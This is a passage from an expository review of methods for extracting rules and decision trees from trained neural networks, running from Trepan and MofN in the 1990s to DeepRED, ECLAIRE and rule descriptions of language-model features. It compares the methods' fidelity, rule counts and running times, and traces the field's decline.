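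This does not conflict with the proof that exact extraction is NP-hard. For the earlier network, built from a formula with 50 variables and a single satisfying setting, Trepan would almost certainly get only zeros in its sample and return a tree with one leaf, "always 0". It saves time by not searching for the one exception, so its output does not show whether one exists.

Craven designed the program on the conjecture that for many problems no short description matches the network perfectly. The limit on the tree's size can then make it a poor match for the network. If the network computes the parity of 20 features, a tree with 15 single-feature tests would agree with it on exactly half of all inputs, because no path could test all 20 features.

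Craven left open the question of how much fidelity a given amount of computing can achieve, and the theoretical results he reviewed did not settle it. An algorithm by Bshouty could learn any decision tree over Boolean features from queries, but its running time depended on the size of the smallest exact tree, which may be very large. Another, by Auer and colleagues, came close to the best possible tree of a fixed depth, but its running time grew exponentially with the depth. Later work has provided some guarantees. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) describes an algorithm related to Trepan that uses learning theory to estimate how many examples and tests it needs. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for turning networks into trees, but the algorithm has to read the network's internal values and assumes that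 they encode the intermediate steps linearly.

### Keeping the rules sound

Trepan's trees may be wrong for any input on which the program did not query the network. Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, wanted a method whose rules were provably sound, meaning that every rule holds for the network. They reduced the search by partially ordering the inputs, so that the network's output for one input could determine its output for many others.

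Craven's five-input unit shows why an ordering helps. Switching on x1, x2 or x3, or switching off x5, never lowers its sum. So if the unit is on, it stays on after any of these changes, and if it is off, it stays off after the reverse changes. The unit's outputs for seven well-chosen inputs are therefore enough to determine its outputs for all 32. The unit is only just on for three of the seven and only just off for the other four. The order is partial because some inputs cannot be compared, such as one with only x2 on and one with only x3 on.

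Garcez and colleagues proved that their method is sound and complete for a class of networks they call regular, so the rules also cover everything the network accepts. The ordering does not remove the exponential worst case, since the 20-input unit that switches on when ten inputs are on still has 184,756 combinations of inputs that only just switch it on.

Networks in general are not regular, but they contain regular subnetworks. The method extracts rules from each subnetwork and combines them in a way that keeps them sound. In an earlier technical report on the method, D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (1998) stated that they had to drop completeness to do this. A user can rely on the rules the method returns, but the network may accept cases that none of them covers. Soundness alone is a weak guarantee, since an empty list of rules is sound. The value of the guarantee depends on how much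 of the network's behaviour the rules cover.

### Generality against scale

Craven observed that, among the methods that preceded Trepan, the most general scaled worst. Thrun's validity interval analysis is slow, but it works on almost any feedforward network and with both discrete and continuous features. Alexander and Mozer's templates cover huge numbers of rules quickly, but they need discrete features, S-shaped units that behave like switches, and hidden units that are individually meaningful. The least general methods need networks made of units that each respond to one small region of the inputs. Each of those units translates directly into a rule, so no search is needed.

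Craven drew this pattern from a survey of existing programs and used it to argue for his own, so it may not hold in general. But the hardness proof explains part of it. Unless P equals NP, a fast method must restrict the networks it accepts or allow some errors, and most fast methods of the time did both.

A specially trained or built network may predict less well than an ordinary one, a drawback of restricting the networks that running times do not measure. In Craven's view, extracting rules from the special network leaves open the question of how to understand the better one. Trepan avoids this problem by accepting any classifier that takes a list of features and returns a class, including combinations of several networks.

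By 1996, anyone with a trained network and its training data could extract a small decision tree from it in polynomial time. Intractability ruled out a guarantee that the tree would match the network on every input, but it did not prevent extraction. If people still found little use for extracted rules, exponential search cannot be the only reason. The approximate rules may have been too unfaithful or too long, which experiments would have to test.

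## What experiments of the 1990s measured

Towell and Shavlik ran MofN and their conjunctive search program, Subset, on the same trained networks, so any difference between the rule sets comes from the programs. Both of their main tasks concerned DNA. The first was to recognize promoters, the short sequences at which a cell begins to read a gene. It had 106 examples, each 57 DNA letters long, and half of them were promoters. The second was to find splice junctions, the points at which a cell cuts out superfluous DNA while making a protein. It had 3,190 examples of 60 letters each, but Towell and Shavlik used only 1,000 of them because of limits on computing.

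The networks started from rules in the biological literature, which were poor classifiers on their own. The promoter rules, for instance, matched none of the 106 examples. The trained promoter network had about 3,000 connections. Towell and Shavlik used tenfold cross-validation. They split the examples into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served once as the test set. They ran this procedure ten times and averaged the results.

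### Hundreds of rules or about ten

Subset returned an average of 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. MofN returned fewer rules than the biologists' own sets, which had 14 for promoters and 21 for splice junctions. One MofN set for promoters had nine rules.

MofN's shorter rule sets also matched the networks better. On the training examples, fidelity was 99% with MofN and 87% with Subset for promoters, and 93% and 86% for splice junctions. Subset's rules were inexact, and the program's limits held each set to about 300 rules, so the rule counts don't show how long an exact description would be. When Towell and Shavlik tightened the limits to get a set short enough to print, about three dozen rules remained, and these were wrong on about 25% of the training examples. Three of the printed rules list the possible pairs from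 three intermediate conditions, and a single "2 of 3" rule could replace all three.

Both programs' rules usually disagreed with the network on the few training examples that it got wrong. For promoters, Subset's rules agreed with the network on 24% of these examples and MofN's on 10%. For splice junctions, the figures were 38% and 31%. (MofN's overall 99% for promoters must be slightly too high, since its rules agreed with the network on only 98% of the examples that the network got right.) When there are only two classes, rules that disagree with a mistaken network are correct, so this disagreement helps accuracy. But the rules would usually not have explained why the network made a particular mistake.

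On new promoter examples, MofN's rules were about as accurate as the networks and significantly more accurate than those of C4.5, a popular program that learns decision trees and rules directly from data. On splice junctions, C4.5 was as accurate as both, so a user who only needed accurate, readable rules for that task would not have needed the network.

Towell and Shavlik defended Subset by pointing out that its rule sets were smaller than many hand-built expert systems, and so at least potentially manageable. But people wrote each rule of an expert system for a reason they could state, while Subset's rules can be repetitive and hide the pattern they share. Saito and Nakano's earlier program had produced larger sets still. Even with a limit of four conditions per rule, it extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 output units, so at that rate the whole network would need over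 9,000.

Towell and Shavlik could check exact extraction only on two small artificial tasks from the MONK's problems, which have six features and 432 possible inputs, few enough to test them all. In one task, an input belongs to the class if exactly two of six conditions hold. Expressing this takes 15 conjunctive rules with six conditions each, or a single rule that combines two M-of-N conditions (at least two hold, and not at least three). The researchers started networks from deliberately damaged versions of the correct rules and enlarged the training set until the network and both extracted rule sets classified all 432 inputs correctly.

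Whenever MofN learned this task, it recovered the correct rule. It usually needed fewer examples than the network did, because it discarded small weights that were causing mistakes. Subset sometimes did well too, but in one case it never learned the simpler of the two tasks, which the network reliably learned from half of the inputs. The results leave out seven of the 15 damaged versions of the "exactly two" rule, because the networks that started from them could not fit their training examples.

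### Ten thousand rules for a robot arm

Thrun trained a tiny network on 8,192 examples to predict the position of a robot arm's tip from the arm's joint angles. The paper lists four inputs, five hidden units and four outputs, though the arm has five joints. With five inputs, the network would have about 45 connections. Thrun then extracted rules for whether a position was safe, meaning the arm would not hit the table.

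Validity interval analysis proves each rule before accepting it, so the rules were right about the network wherever they applied. Covering all the joint positions was difficult. The first ten rules covered 30.2% of them, the first 100 covered 47.8%, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%. (The paper's text says that 11 rules cover more than half, which doesn't fit these figures.) Some rules were very general, such as the one about joints 2 and 3 quoted earlier, which covers 17.1% of the positions. But the rules became more and more specific near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions.

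No finite number of such rules can cover everything, because each one describes a box of joint angles and the boundary is curved. Thrun doubted that anyone would find a way to turn arbitrary networks accurately into compact rule sets, and wrote that "neural networks are their own best description". For this network, 10,000 rules are certainly a worse description than 45 weights. But the result also depends on the choice to write rules as boxes, since an engineer could state the condition for the real arm in a line of trigonometry.

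### Small trees with some mistakes

In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1994) learned rules from the network's answers instead of searching for them. They reported that this was more efficient than conventional search for both conjunctive and M-of-N rules. The conjunctive rules were still not readable, and their later paper on Trepan cited the 1994 work as evidence that programs of this type typically produce rule sets far too complex to comprehend.

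In his thesis, Craven tested Trepan, which extracts decision trees, on six classification tasks. Trepan used at least 10,000 cases for each split in a tree, and no tree could have more than 31 tests. Craven also applied it to two networks that other researchers had trained for their own purposes. One predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, and the other controlled elevators in a simulated building. The table compares these results with the earlier ones and with those of NeuroRule, Lu and colleagues' pruning method. For trees, the number of "conditions" is the total number of feature values listed in the tests.

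| Task and program | Examples | Network | What the program extracted | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters, Subset | 106 | about 3,000 connections | 322 rules, 1,582 conditions | 87% (training examples) |
| Promoters, MofN | 106 | about 3,000 connections | 9 rules in the printed set | 99% (training examples) |
| Splice junctions, Subset | 1,000 | built from 21 rules | 364 rules, 1,072 conditions | 86% (training examples) |
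| Splice junctions, MofN | 1,000 | built from 21 rules | fewer than 21 rules | 93% (training examples) |
| Robot arm, validity interval analysis | 8,192 | about 45 connections | 10,000 rules | exact, on 84.4% of positions |
| Artificial records, NeuroRule | 1,000 | 17 connections after pruning | 4 rules and a default | not reported |
| Protein-coding DNA, Trepan | 20,000 | 2,641 weights and biases | 9.0 tests, 70.5 conditions | 94.1% |
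| Heart disease, Trepan | 303 | 267 weights and biases | 10.7 tests, 24.4 conditions | 96.0% |
| Stress in English words, Trepan | 5,438 | 2,342 weights and biases | 26.2 tests, 68.8 conditions | 91.0% |
| Promoters (larger set), Trepan | 468 | 2,277 weights and biases | 11.7 tests, 105.5 conditions | 89.1% |
| Telephone faults, Trepan | 2,686 | 20 networks, 10,839 weights and biases | 9.5 tests, 26.3 conditions | 89.3% |
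| Votes in Congress, Trepan | 435 | 673 weights and biases | 11.5 tests, 29.7 conditions | 96.8% |
| Exchange rate, Trepan | 1,607 days | 69 inputs, 15 hidden units | 5 tests, 14 conditions | about 80% |
| Elevator control, Trepan | 16,623 | 47 inputs, 20 hidden units | 4 tests, 14 conditions | 89–92% |

Craven measured fidelity on examples that neither the network nor Trepan had seen, which is a harder test than agreement on training examples. Part of the agreement still comes from both models being accurate. On the protein-coding task, the network classified 94.1% of examples correctly, and a C4.5 tree learned directly from the data classified 90.4% correctly. With only two possible answers, the network and the tree must agree on at least 84.5% of cases, even though C4.5 never used the network. Trepan's fidelity of 94.1% should be compared with that figure. For heart disease, the same calculation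 guarantees only 59.1% agreement, so Trepan's fidelity of 96.0% is more impressive there.

Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all six tasks, by 1.6 to 8.6 percentage points, and less accurate than the networks by 0.9 to 3.3 points. Some were also much smaller than C4.5's. For protein-coding DNA, Trepan's tree used nine tests and C4.5's used 153.

The exchange-rate tree reached a fidelity of nearly 80% with its first test, and growing it to 31 tests did not improve this significantly. Trading on the tree's predictions would still have earned almost the same profits as trading on the network's. Many of the network's predictions were close to zero, and Craven concluded that the tree matched the large predicted movements better than the small ones. The elevator tree differed from its network mostly in situations where the network rated stopping and continuing about equally. Fidelity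 counts these differences the same as serious ones, so a score of 80% or 90% can understate how much of the network's behaviour a tree captures.

The low figure for telephone faults has a different cause. Many features in this task depended on one another, so the extra cases that Trepan generates were misleading. When Craven ran Trepan without them, fidelity rose from 89.3% to over 95%.

### A formula recovered from 17 connections

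In the earlier age-and-salary example, NeuroRule recovered the formula behind the data in four rules for group A. C4.5's rule generator produced 18 rules from the same records, including eight for group A. Lu and colleagues do not report how faithful the rules are to the network, but the pruned network classified all 1,000 test records correctly, so the rules and the network should agree on those records.

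The comparison gave NeuroRule an advantage. Before training, Lu and colleagues divided salaries into steps of 25,000 and ages into steps of ten years, and the formula's cut-offs all fall on the boundaries between these steps. C4.5 had to find the cut-offs from the raw numbers and produced values such as 98,469 instead of 100,000.

On a more complicated formula, NeuroRule produced five rules for group A and C4.5 produced ten. Two of NeuroRule's five rules were always right in a test on 10,000 records, but another was right only 78.3% of the time. Across the eight formulas tested, the pruned networks were more accurate than C4.5 on three, less accurate on four and equally accurate on one. NeuroRule's clearest advantage was therefore its shorter rule sets.

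### Counting rules to measure readability

These studies measured readability by counting rules, tests or conditions. None reports an experiment in which people tried to use the results. Craven acknowledged that comprehensibility is hard to measure and used size as a substitute, citing psychological evidence that people prefer simple concepts. Towell and Shavlik judged the length of individual rules against the limits of short-term memory described in George Miller's 1956 paper "The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two".

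They also examined the content of the rules. MofN and Subset had both dropped the biologists' conditions about the twist of the DNA molecule, which suggested that those conditions mattered less than the biologists' theory implied. Supporters of rule extraction hoped for this kind of discovery. But Towell and Shavlik were not completely satisfied with the readability of the MofN rules, which they called "somewhat murky".

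Which of two rule sets is shorter can depend on whether one counts rules or conditions. For stress in English words, Craven's version of MofN, with its clustering penalty, extracted an average of 17.5 rules with 661.9 conditions in total, while C4.5 produced 233.5 rules with 466.5 conditions. MofN's set had about one-thirteenth as many rules but about 40% more conditions, because its rules averaged about 38 conditions each and C4.5's averaged two. Neither count measures how quickly a person would understand the rules.

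The same model can differ in measured size depending on whether it is written as a tree or as rules. In one experiment, Trepan's promoter trees had an average of 119.7 conditions. Rewriting them as rules gave an average of only 6.7 rules but 217.7 conditions, because a test near the top of a tree must be repeated in every rule that comes from the branches below it.

### How far the evidence reaches

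The researchers who designed these methods also chose the data, trained most of the networks and ran the comparisons. Much of the evidence comes from one group at the University of Wisconsin, where Shavlik supervised Craven's thesis, and both sets of experiments included promoters. The largest data set had 20,000 examples. Apart from the collection of 20 networks for telephone faults, each network had at most a few thousand connections.

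Many of the tasks and networks also suited the extraction methods. Lu and colleagues pruned their networks heavily, and Towell and Shavlik, whose networks began as symbolic rules, warned that DNA problems might be ideal for M-of-N rules. Craven chose six tasks on which networks predicted better than decision trees, since there would otherwise be little reason to extract anything. This is a reasonable way to test Trepan, but it doesn't show how common such tasks are. The exchange-rate and elevator networks are better evidence that extraction works on ordinary networks, because the people who trained them weren't planning to extract rules.

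One of Craven's results suggests that special training sometimes mattered less than researchers had assumed. When he left the clustering penalty out of training, his version of MofN extracted rules of essentially the same accuracy and length on promoters. On stress in English words, accuracy was also essentially unchanged, but the average rule set had 108 more conditions.

There is much less evidence on running time than on length. Towell and Shavlik compared the growth rates of their programs instead of timing them. Neither Thrun's paper nor that of Lu and colleagues gives any timings. Craven treated the size of the problems that Trepan could handle as indirect evidence that it scaled. None of these experiments tests the exponential growth directly, because the programs that searched for rules used limits or shortcuts to avoid it.

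### Conjunctive rules or extraction in general

The best evidence of a limit on conjunctive rules comes from experiments that changed the kind of rule and kept the network the same. Subset and MofN can be compared this way, although they also differ in how they find their rules. Craven isolated the effect of the kind of rule better by running Trepan with and without M-of-N tests. On promoters, a tree with a single M-of-N test matched the network more often than much larger trees that tested one feature at a time. Thrun's rules were also conjunctive, since each was a box that set limits on the joint angles. He needed 10,000 of them, both because boxes fit a curved boundary badly and because he accepted only rules that were provably valid.

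Some difficulties remained when Craven allowed both M-of-N tests and mistakes. For stress in English words, fidelity kept rising as the trees grew, so users had to choose between a readable tree and a faithful one. The promoter trees in the 1996 conference paper had a fidelity of 85.7% with 23.8 conditions. The thesis used a revised program with larger samples and a higher size limit, and its promoter trees reached 89.1% with 105.5 conditions, more than four times as many.

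Craven's explanation was that the promoter networks gave significant weight to many of the 57 DNA positions, so only a fairly large tree could describe them. This is the closest these experiments come to showing a general limit on extraction, but it is still a result about decision trees. Craven proposed adapting Trepan to produce other kinds of description that might fit such networks better.

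## Attempts on larger and deeper networks

Neural networks became popular again after 2010, when computers were many times faster than in the 1990s. Rule-extraction methods scaled up much less than the networks did, which suggests that neither slow machines nor a lack of interest had been the main obstacle. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) covers 89 papers describing 81 distinct methods, most of them for networks with no more than three hidden layers.

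### From one hidden layer to several

With one hidden layer, a decompositional method substitutes the hidden units' rules into the output unit's rules once. Every further layer requires another substitution. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016), in *DeepRED*, knew of no program that anyone had tested on networks with several hidden layers, so they extended an older one that handled a single layer. DeepRED works backwards from the output:

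1. It runs the training examples through the network and records the activation of every unit.
2. It learns a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the last hidden layer. The tree's rules have conditions such as "h2 is above 0.5".
3. For each of these conditions, it learns another tree that predicts from the layer below whether the condition holds. It repeats this until it reaches the inputs.
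4. It substitutes the rules into one another, layer by layer, and deletes contradictory rules and redundant conditions.

Step 4 can multiply the number of rules. If a rule has three conditions and the layer below can satisfy each of them in ten ways, the substitution produces up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 rules, and the next layer down can multiply them again.

Zilke and colleagues tested five small networks. The one with the most weights, about 7,900, was only three times the size of Craven's network for protein-coding DNA. Of 141 runs, 65 failed. Of these, 54 exceeded 10,000 MB of memory, mostly during merging, and 11 took more than 24 hours. The largest network distinguished handwritten 1s from other digits in images of 784 pixels, and only four of its 21 runs succeeded. All four needed a preliminary step that removed pixels the network did not need.

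DeepRED did best on a network that Zilke and colleagues built by hand to compute the parity of eight inputs, using five hidden layers. Using 150 of the 256 possible inputs, it extracted rules that matched the network perfectly. A decision tree trained on the network's outputs for the same inputs did no better than chance on new ones, so looking inside the network clearly helped here. But DeepRED produced 128 rules with eight conditions each, because its merging step removes the intermediate terms that keep a description of parity short.

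Results were mixed on two artificial tasks with five features. One task involved comparisons between features, such as "x3 is greater than x4", which are awkward to express in a tree. On that task, DeepRED's best rules were shorter and more faithful than the black-box tree's. The black-box method did better on the other task, which was better suited to trees.

### What better algorithms eased

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, removed the multiplication of rules from the merging step. Their program, ECLAIRE, learns a set of rules that predict the network's answer from each hidden layer. For each of these rules, it marks the training examples that satisfy all the conditions, then learns new rules that predict this mark directly from the inputs. A rule with three conditions therefore needs one new set of rules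 instead of every combination of rules from three sets. ECLAIRE collects the new rules in a common list and decides each case by a vote among them.

When ECLAIRE uses C5.0, the successor to C4.5, to learn rules, its running time grows at most in proportion to dN³m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of training examples and m the width of the widest layer. Doubling the number of layers doubles the bound, and doubling the number of examples multiplies it by eight. Like Trepan, ECLAIRE can run in polynomial time because its rules only approximate the network.

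The table shows average results on a 2016 laptop. The version of DeepRED in this comparison also uses C5.0. The last column gives a black-box baseline, in which C5.0 learns rules from only the network's inputs and outputs.

| Task and hidden layers | DeepRED | ECLAIRE | Black-box C5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Exactly one of two features", plus eight irrelevant features (64, 32, 16) | 9,150 rules, 391 s, 88.1% fidelity | 87 rules, 4 s, 91.4% | default only, 0.2 s, 53.0% |
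| Breast cancer, immunohistochemical type (128, 16) | 4,141 rules, 329 s, 92.3% | 48 rules, 61 s, 94.7% | 22 rules, 21 s, 93.0% |
| Breast cancer, histological type (128, 16) | 599 rules, 523 s, 89.3% | 30 rules, 54 s, 89.4% | 13 rules, 17 s, 89.3% |
| Particle physics, MAGIC (64, 32, 16) | 5,143 rules, 708 s, 81.0% | 396 rules, 58 s, 87.4% | 58 rules, 3 s, 85.4% |
| Particle physics, MiniBooNE (128, 64, 32, 16, 8) | 263 rules, 3,983 s, 86.4% | 1,485 rules, 2,931 s, 94.6% | 151 rules, 87 s, 94.1% |
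| Letters of the alphabet (128, 64) | 16,203 rules, 2,849 s, 4.1% | 1,219 rules, 473 s, 55.7% | 468 rules, 5 s, 60.3% |

On the particle-physics tasks, most of DeepRED's settings exceeded a six-hour limit, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had to let its trees split only large groups of examples. Its times would have been longer without this restriction, which also made its rule set for MiniBooNE short but not very faithful. The number of rules varied widely between runs. On the first task, its standard deviation was about 16,000, larger than the average.

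ECLAIRE clearly improved on DeepRED, but its advantage over the black-box baseline was usually small. The exception was the first task, where the baseline found no rules. On MiniBooNE, ECLAIRE's fidelity was half a percentage point higher than the baseline's, but it took 34 times as long and produced ten times as many rules. On letters, it did worse than the baseline until Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also let it learn rules directly from the inputs, which raised its fidelity to 64.7% with 1,842 rules.

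ECLAIRE's rule sets still grew with the network and the amount of data. Using half the training examples roughly halved the time and the number of rules, and lowered fidelity by no more than half a percentage point. Later work of this kind has not used much larger networks. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) used networks with 32 to 128 hidden nodes, and reports accuracies of 92.6% to 94% for the rules and 95.1% to 96.3% for the networks.

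### What faster machines eased

Faster computers helped black-box methods most, because these methods mainly need to run the network and learn from its outputs. The C5.0 baseline took less than 90 seconds on MiniBooNE, which has 130,065 examples, while the largest data set in Craven's experiments had 20,000.

Vilone and Longo (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, compared five black-box programs designed by other researchers. They used 15 data sets of 12,330 to 581,012 cases each, and trained networks with two hidden layers of up to 256 units each. They limited one program, Trepan, to small trees to save time. Another, C4.5Rule-PANE, adds random cases to the training data, labels all the cases with the network's outputs, and uses C4.5 to learn rules from them. The table gives five of the 15 results.

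| Data set | Cases | Classes | C4.5Rule-PANE | Trepan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 45,207 | 2 | 1,079 rules, 98.5% fidelity | 2 rules, 97.0% |
| Adult income | 48,842 | 2 | 1,152 rules, 97.9% | 9 rules, 90.0% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 20,000 | 26 | 13,826 rules, 79.8% | 4 rules, 14.8% |
| Forest cover | 581,012 | 7 | 150,534 rules, 77.0% | 9 rules, 44.8% |
| Chess endgames | 28,056 | 18 | 24,769 rules, 32.9% | 9 rules, 23.1% |

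C4.5Rule-PANE was more faithful than Trepan on all 15 data sets, but always produced at least 128 times as many rules. For bank marketing, the extra thousand rules added little fidelity. For letters, Trepan's four rules could name at most four of the 26 letters, so its low fidelity partly reflects the limit on tree size. For chess, C4.5Rule-PANE produced nearly as many rules as there were positions in the data, and their predictions still differed from the network's two-thirds of the time.

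In this comparison, rules could have high fidelity without explaining much. For credit-card defaults, Trepan's three rules had a fidelity of 92.5%. Another program reached the same fidelity with a single rule that covered every case and so always gave the same answer.

Faster machines help less with exponential searches, since a computer a thousand times faster can search all subsets of only ten more inputs in the same time. Odense and d'Avila Garcez tried CORELS, a program that finds provably optimal rule lists, on a network with 25 hidden units for the old DNA promoter task, but it ran out of memory. On one layer of a car-evaluation network, a CORELS search took one second with a single condition per rule and 1,800 seconds with up to two, although other settings also differed.

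### Exact rules remained long

Lal and Mithal (2022) returned to exact extraction in *NN2Rules*. A ReLU unit is linear as long as it stays active or stays inactive, so NN2Rules divides the inputs into blocks in which no hidden unit switches between the two. It then finds where in each block the output exceeds the cut-off. In their small example, a network that judges tomatoes by colour and size reduces to two rules for ripe tomatoes, "red and big" and "red and medium".

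The NN2Rules experiments used networks with two hidden layers of six and three units. All features were categorical, so the number of possible inputs was finite. The exact rules in the table describe only the positive class. The last two columns show what remains after dropping rules that apply to no training case.

| Data set | Possible inputs | Exact rules | Rules kept | Fidelity of the rules kept |
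|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% |
| Nursery admissions | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% |

With one input per category, the income network has 277 weights and biases, but NN2Rules uses 12,802 rules to describe it exactly, seven times the number needed to list every distinct positive case in the training data. A shorter exact set may exist, because NN2Rules always adds features to a rule in a fixed order. If a network used only the last of the nine income features, NN2Rules would still have to list every combination of the first eight, producing 54,432 rules when one would be enough. Lal and Mithal acknowledge that the fixed order breaks rules into narrower ones.

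The number of possible inputs was also small enough for a computer to try them all. The experiments therefore show how long exact rules can be for very small networks, but they don't test whether exact extraction is feasible when there are too many inputs to try.

The shortened lists work well on average, but less well on test cases that the network got wrong, where a user may most want an explanation. On those cases, the lists for nursery admissions and cars agreed with the network only 53.1% and 53.8% of the time.

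An alternative is to guarantee explanations one case at a time. An abductive explanation consists of the conditions of a maximally general rule that covers the case. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) combines such explanations into rules for a whole model. On Cora, a collection of scientific papers linked by citations, 77 rules had a fidelity of 90.7%. On PubMed, a similar collection, 31 rules reached 99.9%. An earlier method used 318 rules on Cora and 153 on PubMed, with fidelities of 78.6% and 69.7%. Because fidelity is below 100%, the combined rules are approximate, even though the individual explanations carry a guarantee. The models also avoid the difficulty that hidden units cause, since they only average each paper's features with those of its neighbours and then apply a linear classifier.

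Other researchers change the network to make rules easier to extract. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz, in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, do this by retraining a deep network. *Bern2Edge* (2026) uses a special activation function and reports only 24 to 46 rules for the income data, with an accuracy of 82.9% to 84.2%. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes networks whose units can correspond to operations in a many-valued logic. If every unit does, one can read an exact formula from the network. Otherwise, the formula is an approximation with a measurable error. Like the clustering penalties of the 1990s, these methods don't help with an ordinary network that someone has already trained.

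### Pixels and hidden units as conditions

Even a short and faithful rule set would be hard to understand if its conditions were about pixels. Unlike "the patient has a fever," a condition such as "pixel 412 is brighter than 0.3" means nothing to a reader, and shifting the image slightly changes which pixels matter. Vilone and Longo avoided this difficulty by choosing only data sets whose features people had designed, and left images and text for later work.

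Odense and d'Avila Garcez instead described each layer of an image network in terms of the layer before it. For each hidden unit, they chose a cut-off between "on" and "off", sorted the unit's inputs by weight, and tested M-of-N rules on the top input, then the top two, and so on. A penalty on long rules let them trade accuracy for simplicity. They used the network's real activations as inputs to each layer's rules, so mistakes in one layer's rules did not carry over to the next.

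For one unit in a network that classified pictures of clothing, the most accurate rule had the form "5 of 13". A small penalty reduced it to "3 of 4" and increased the error by about 70%. A heavy penalty reduced it to a single condition and raised the error to about five times the original.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez's main networks recognized handwritten digits. Each had two convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image, then a layer of 128 units and a final layer that gave the answer. The final layer was easy to describe in the two networks trained from start to finish, where rules using as few as three of the 128 units were often more than 99% accurate. The 128-unit layer was the hardest to describe, and allowing longer rules did not remove the errors. They suggest that many of this layer's inputs are individually too weak to belong in a rule but have a large effect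 together. Craven had found something similar in his promoter networks, which used many DNA positions at once.

The short final-layer rules are of limited use by themselves because they refer to hidden units, and the layer that determines what those units respond to is the one the rules describe worst. Training also affected the results, since the search found no rules of any length that accurately described the final layer of a third network, whose first three layers had learned to reconstruct images before the final layer was trained. The search was heuristic, so a better one might find simpler or more accurate rules.

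El Mekkaoui and colleagues also object that decompositional methods describe single units, although concepts are often spread across many units. They consider black-box methods more suitable for deep networks, but warn that these methods may explain the network incompletely or wrongly.

### Rules for language models

Researchers studying language models have recently looked for better terms in which to state rules than individual words or units. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters. Attention heads are the parts that let the model use information from earlier words. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained for the purpose, breaks each head's output into features, of which only a few are active at a time. The researchers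 then looked for rules that predict when a feature is active. One feature is active on "then" when "If" appeared earlier.

About 100 rules of this kind described a majority of the features well. Features in later layers generally needed more rules, and the rules still fitted them less well. Some features also depended on the absence of certain text. One responded to the end of a web address, but the word "twitter" earlier in the text suppressed it. Others depended on how often a word appeared. These behaviours are hard to spot by looking only at texts that activate a feature.

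The test was easier than predicting a feature's activity in ordinary text, because it compared the feature's 100 strongest activations with 100 cases in which it was completely off. The descriptions are also far from a readable account of the whole model. Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from each of the model's 144 attention heads. At 100 rules per feature, describing the sampled features would take 1.44 million rules, which still wouldn't cover the rest of the model or how the features work together.

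In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied larger models but a narrower kind of behaviour. They adapted language models to tasks such as detecting spam or toxic comments. They mostly used a model with 0.8 billion parameters, though some tests used models with up to about 4 billion. J-Miner translates internal activations into words from the model's vocabulary and uses the presence or absence of these words as conditions. The condition "worse" can hold even if the text does not contain that word. It selects the words that best separate the classifier's answers and fits a rule to them.

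Across six yes-or-no tasks, a rule with one such condition agreed with the classifier on 76.7% of test cases, and a rule with 16 conditions agreed on 88.8%. Always giving the most common answer would have matched 50.0% to 57.2%. On five of the tasks, rules with 16 internal conditions agreed with the classifier on an average of 91.6% of cases, compared with 74.6% for rules with 32 literal words. But the rules agreed with the classifiers on only 66.2% of the 281 test cases that the classifiers got wrong.

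The 16-condition rules are short partly because they are weighted sums. Each is a single threshold unit with 16 inputs, and expressing a unit of that size as conjunctive rules can take as many as 12,870 of them. Applying a 16-condition rule to a new text also requires a neural network to determine which conditions hold, either the original classifier or a smaller network with 33 million parameters that Gao and colleagues trained for this purpose.

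Finding the smallest set of conditions that reaches a given fidelity is NP-hard, so J-Miner ranks the candidates instead of searching all combinations. For rules with two conditions, Gao and colleagues could measure how much fidelity this shortcut loses by trying every pair. The best pairs had an average fidelity of 82.1%, compared with 81.1% for the pairs chosen by ranking.

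## What the documents show about the decline

The work on deep networks followed a period in which researchers proposed few new methods for extracting rules. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe a busy 1990s and then a decline, "possibly due to reduced interest in neural networks", but they give no evidence for that cause. Their tables and reference list give dates for 88 of the 89 papers they reviewed, so we can count those papers by period and by type of method.

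### Fewer new methods

| Years | Papers | With a decompositional method | Of these, subset type | Without a decompositional method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–89 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1990–94 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1995–99 | 18 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| 2000–04 | 14 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 2005–09 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 2010–14 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2015–19 | 17 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| 2020–21 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Decompositional methods extract rules unit by unit, and the subset methods among them search for sets of inputs that switch a unit on. El Mekkaoui and colleagues also count MofN and Alexander and Mozer's templates as subset methods, although both avoid most of that search.

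The decline was gradual and did not reach its lowest point until 2010–14. Researchers at the time disagreed about whether the field was fading. Zhou still called rule extraction "a hot topic" in 2004, but Holena (2005), in *Extraction of Fuzzy Logic Rules from Data*, wrote that it had received much attention "especially in the nineties".

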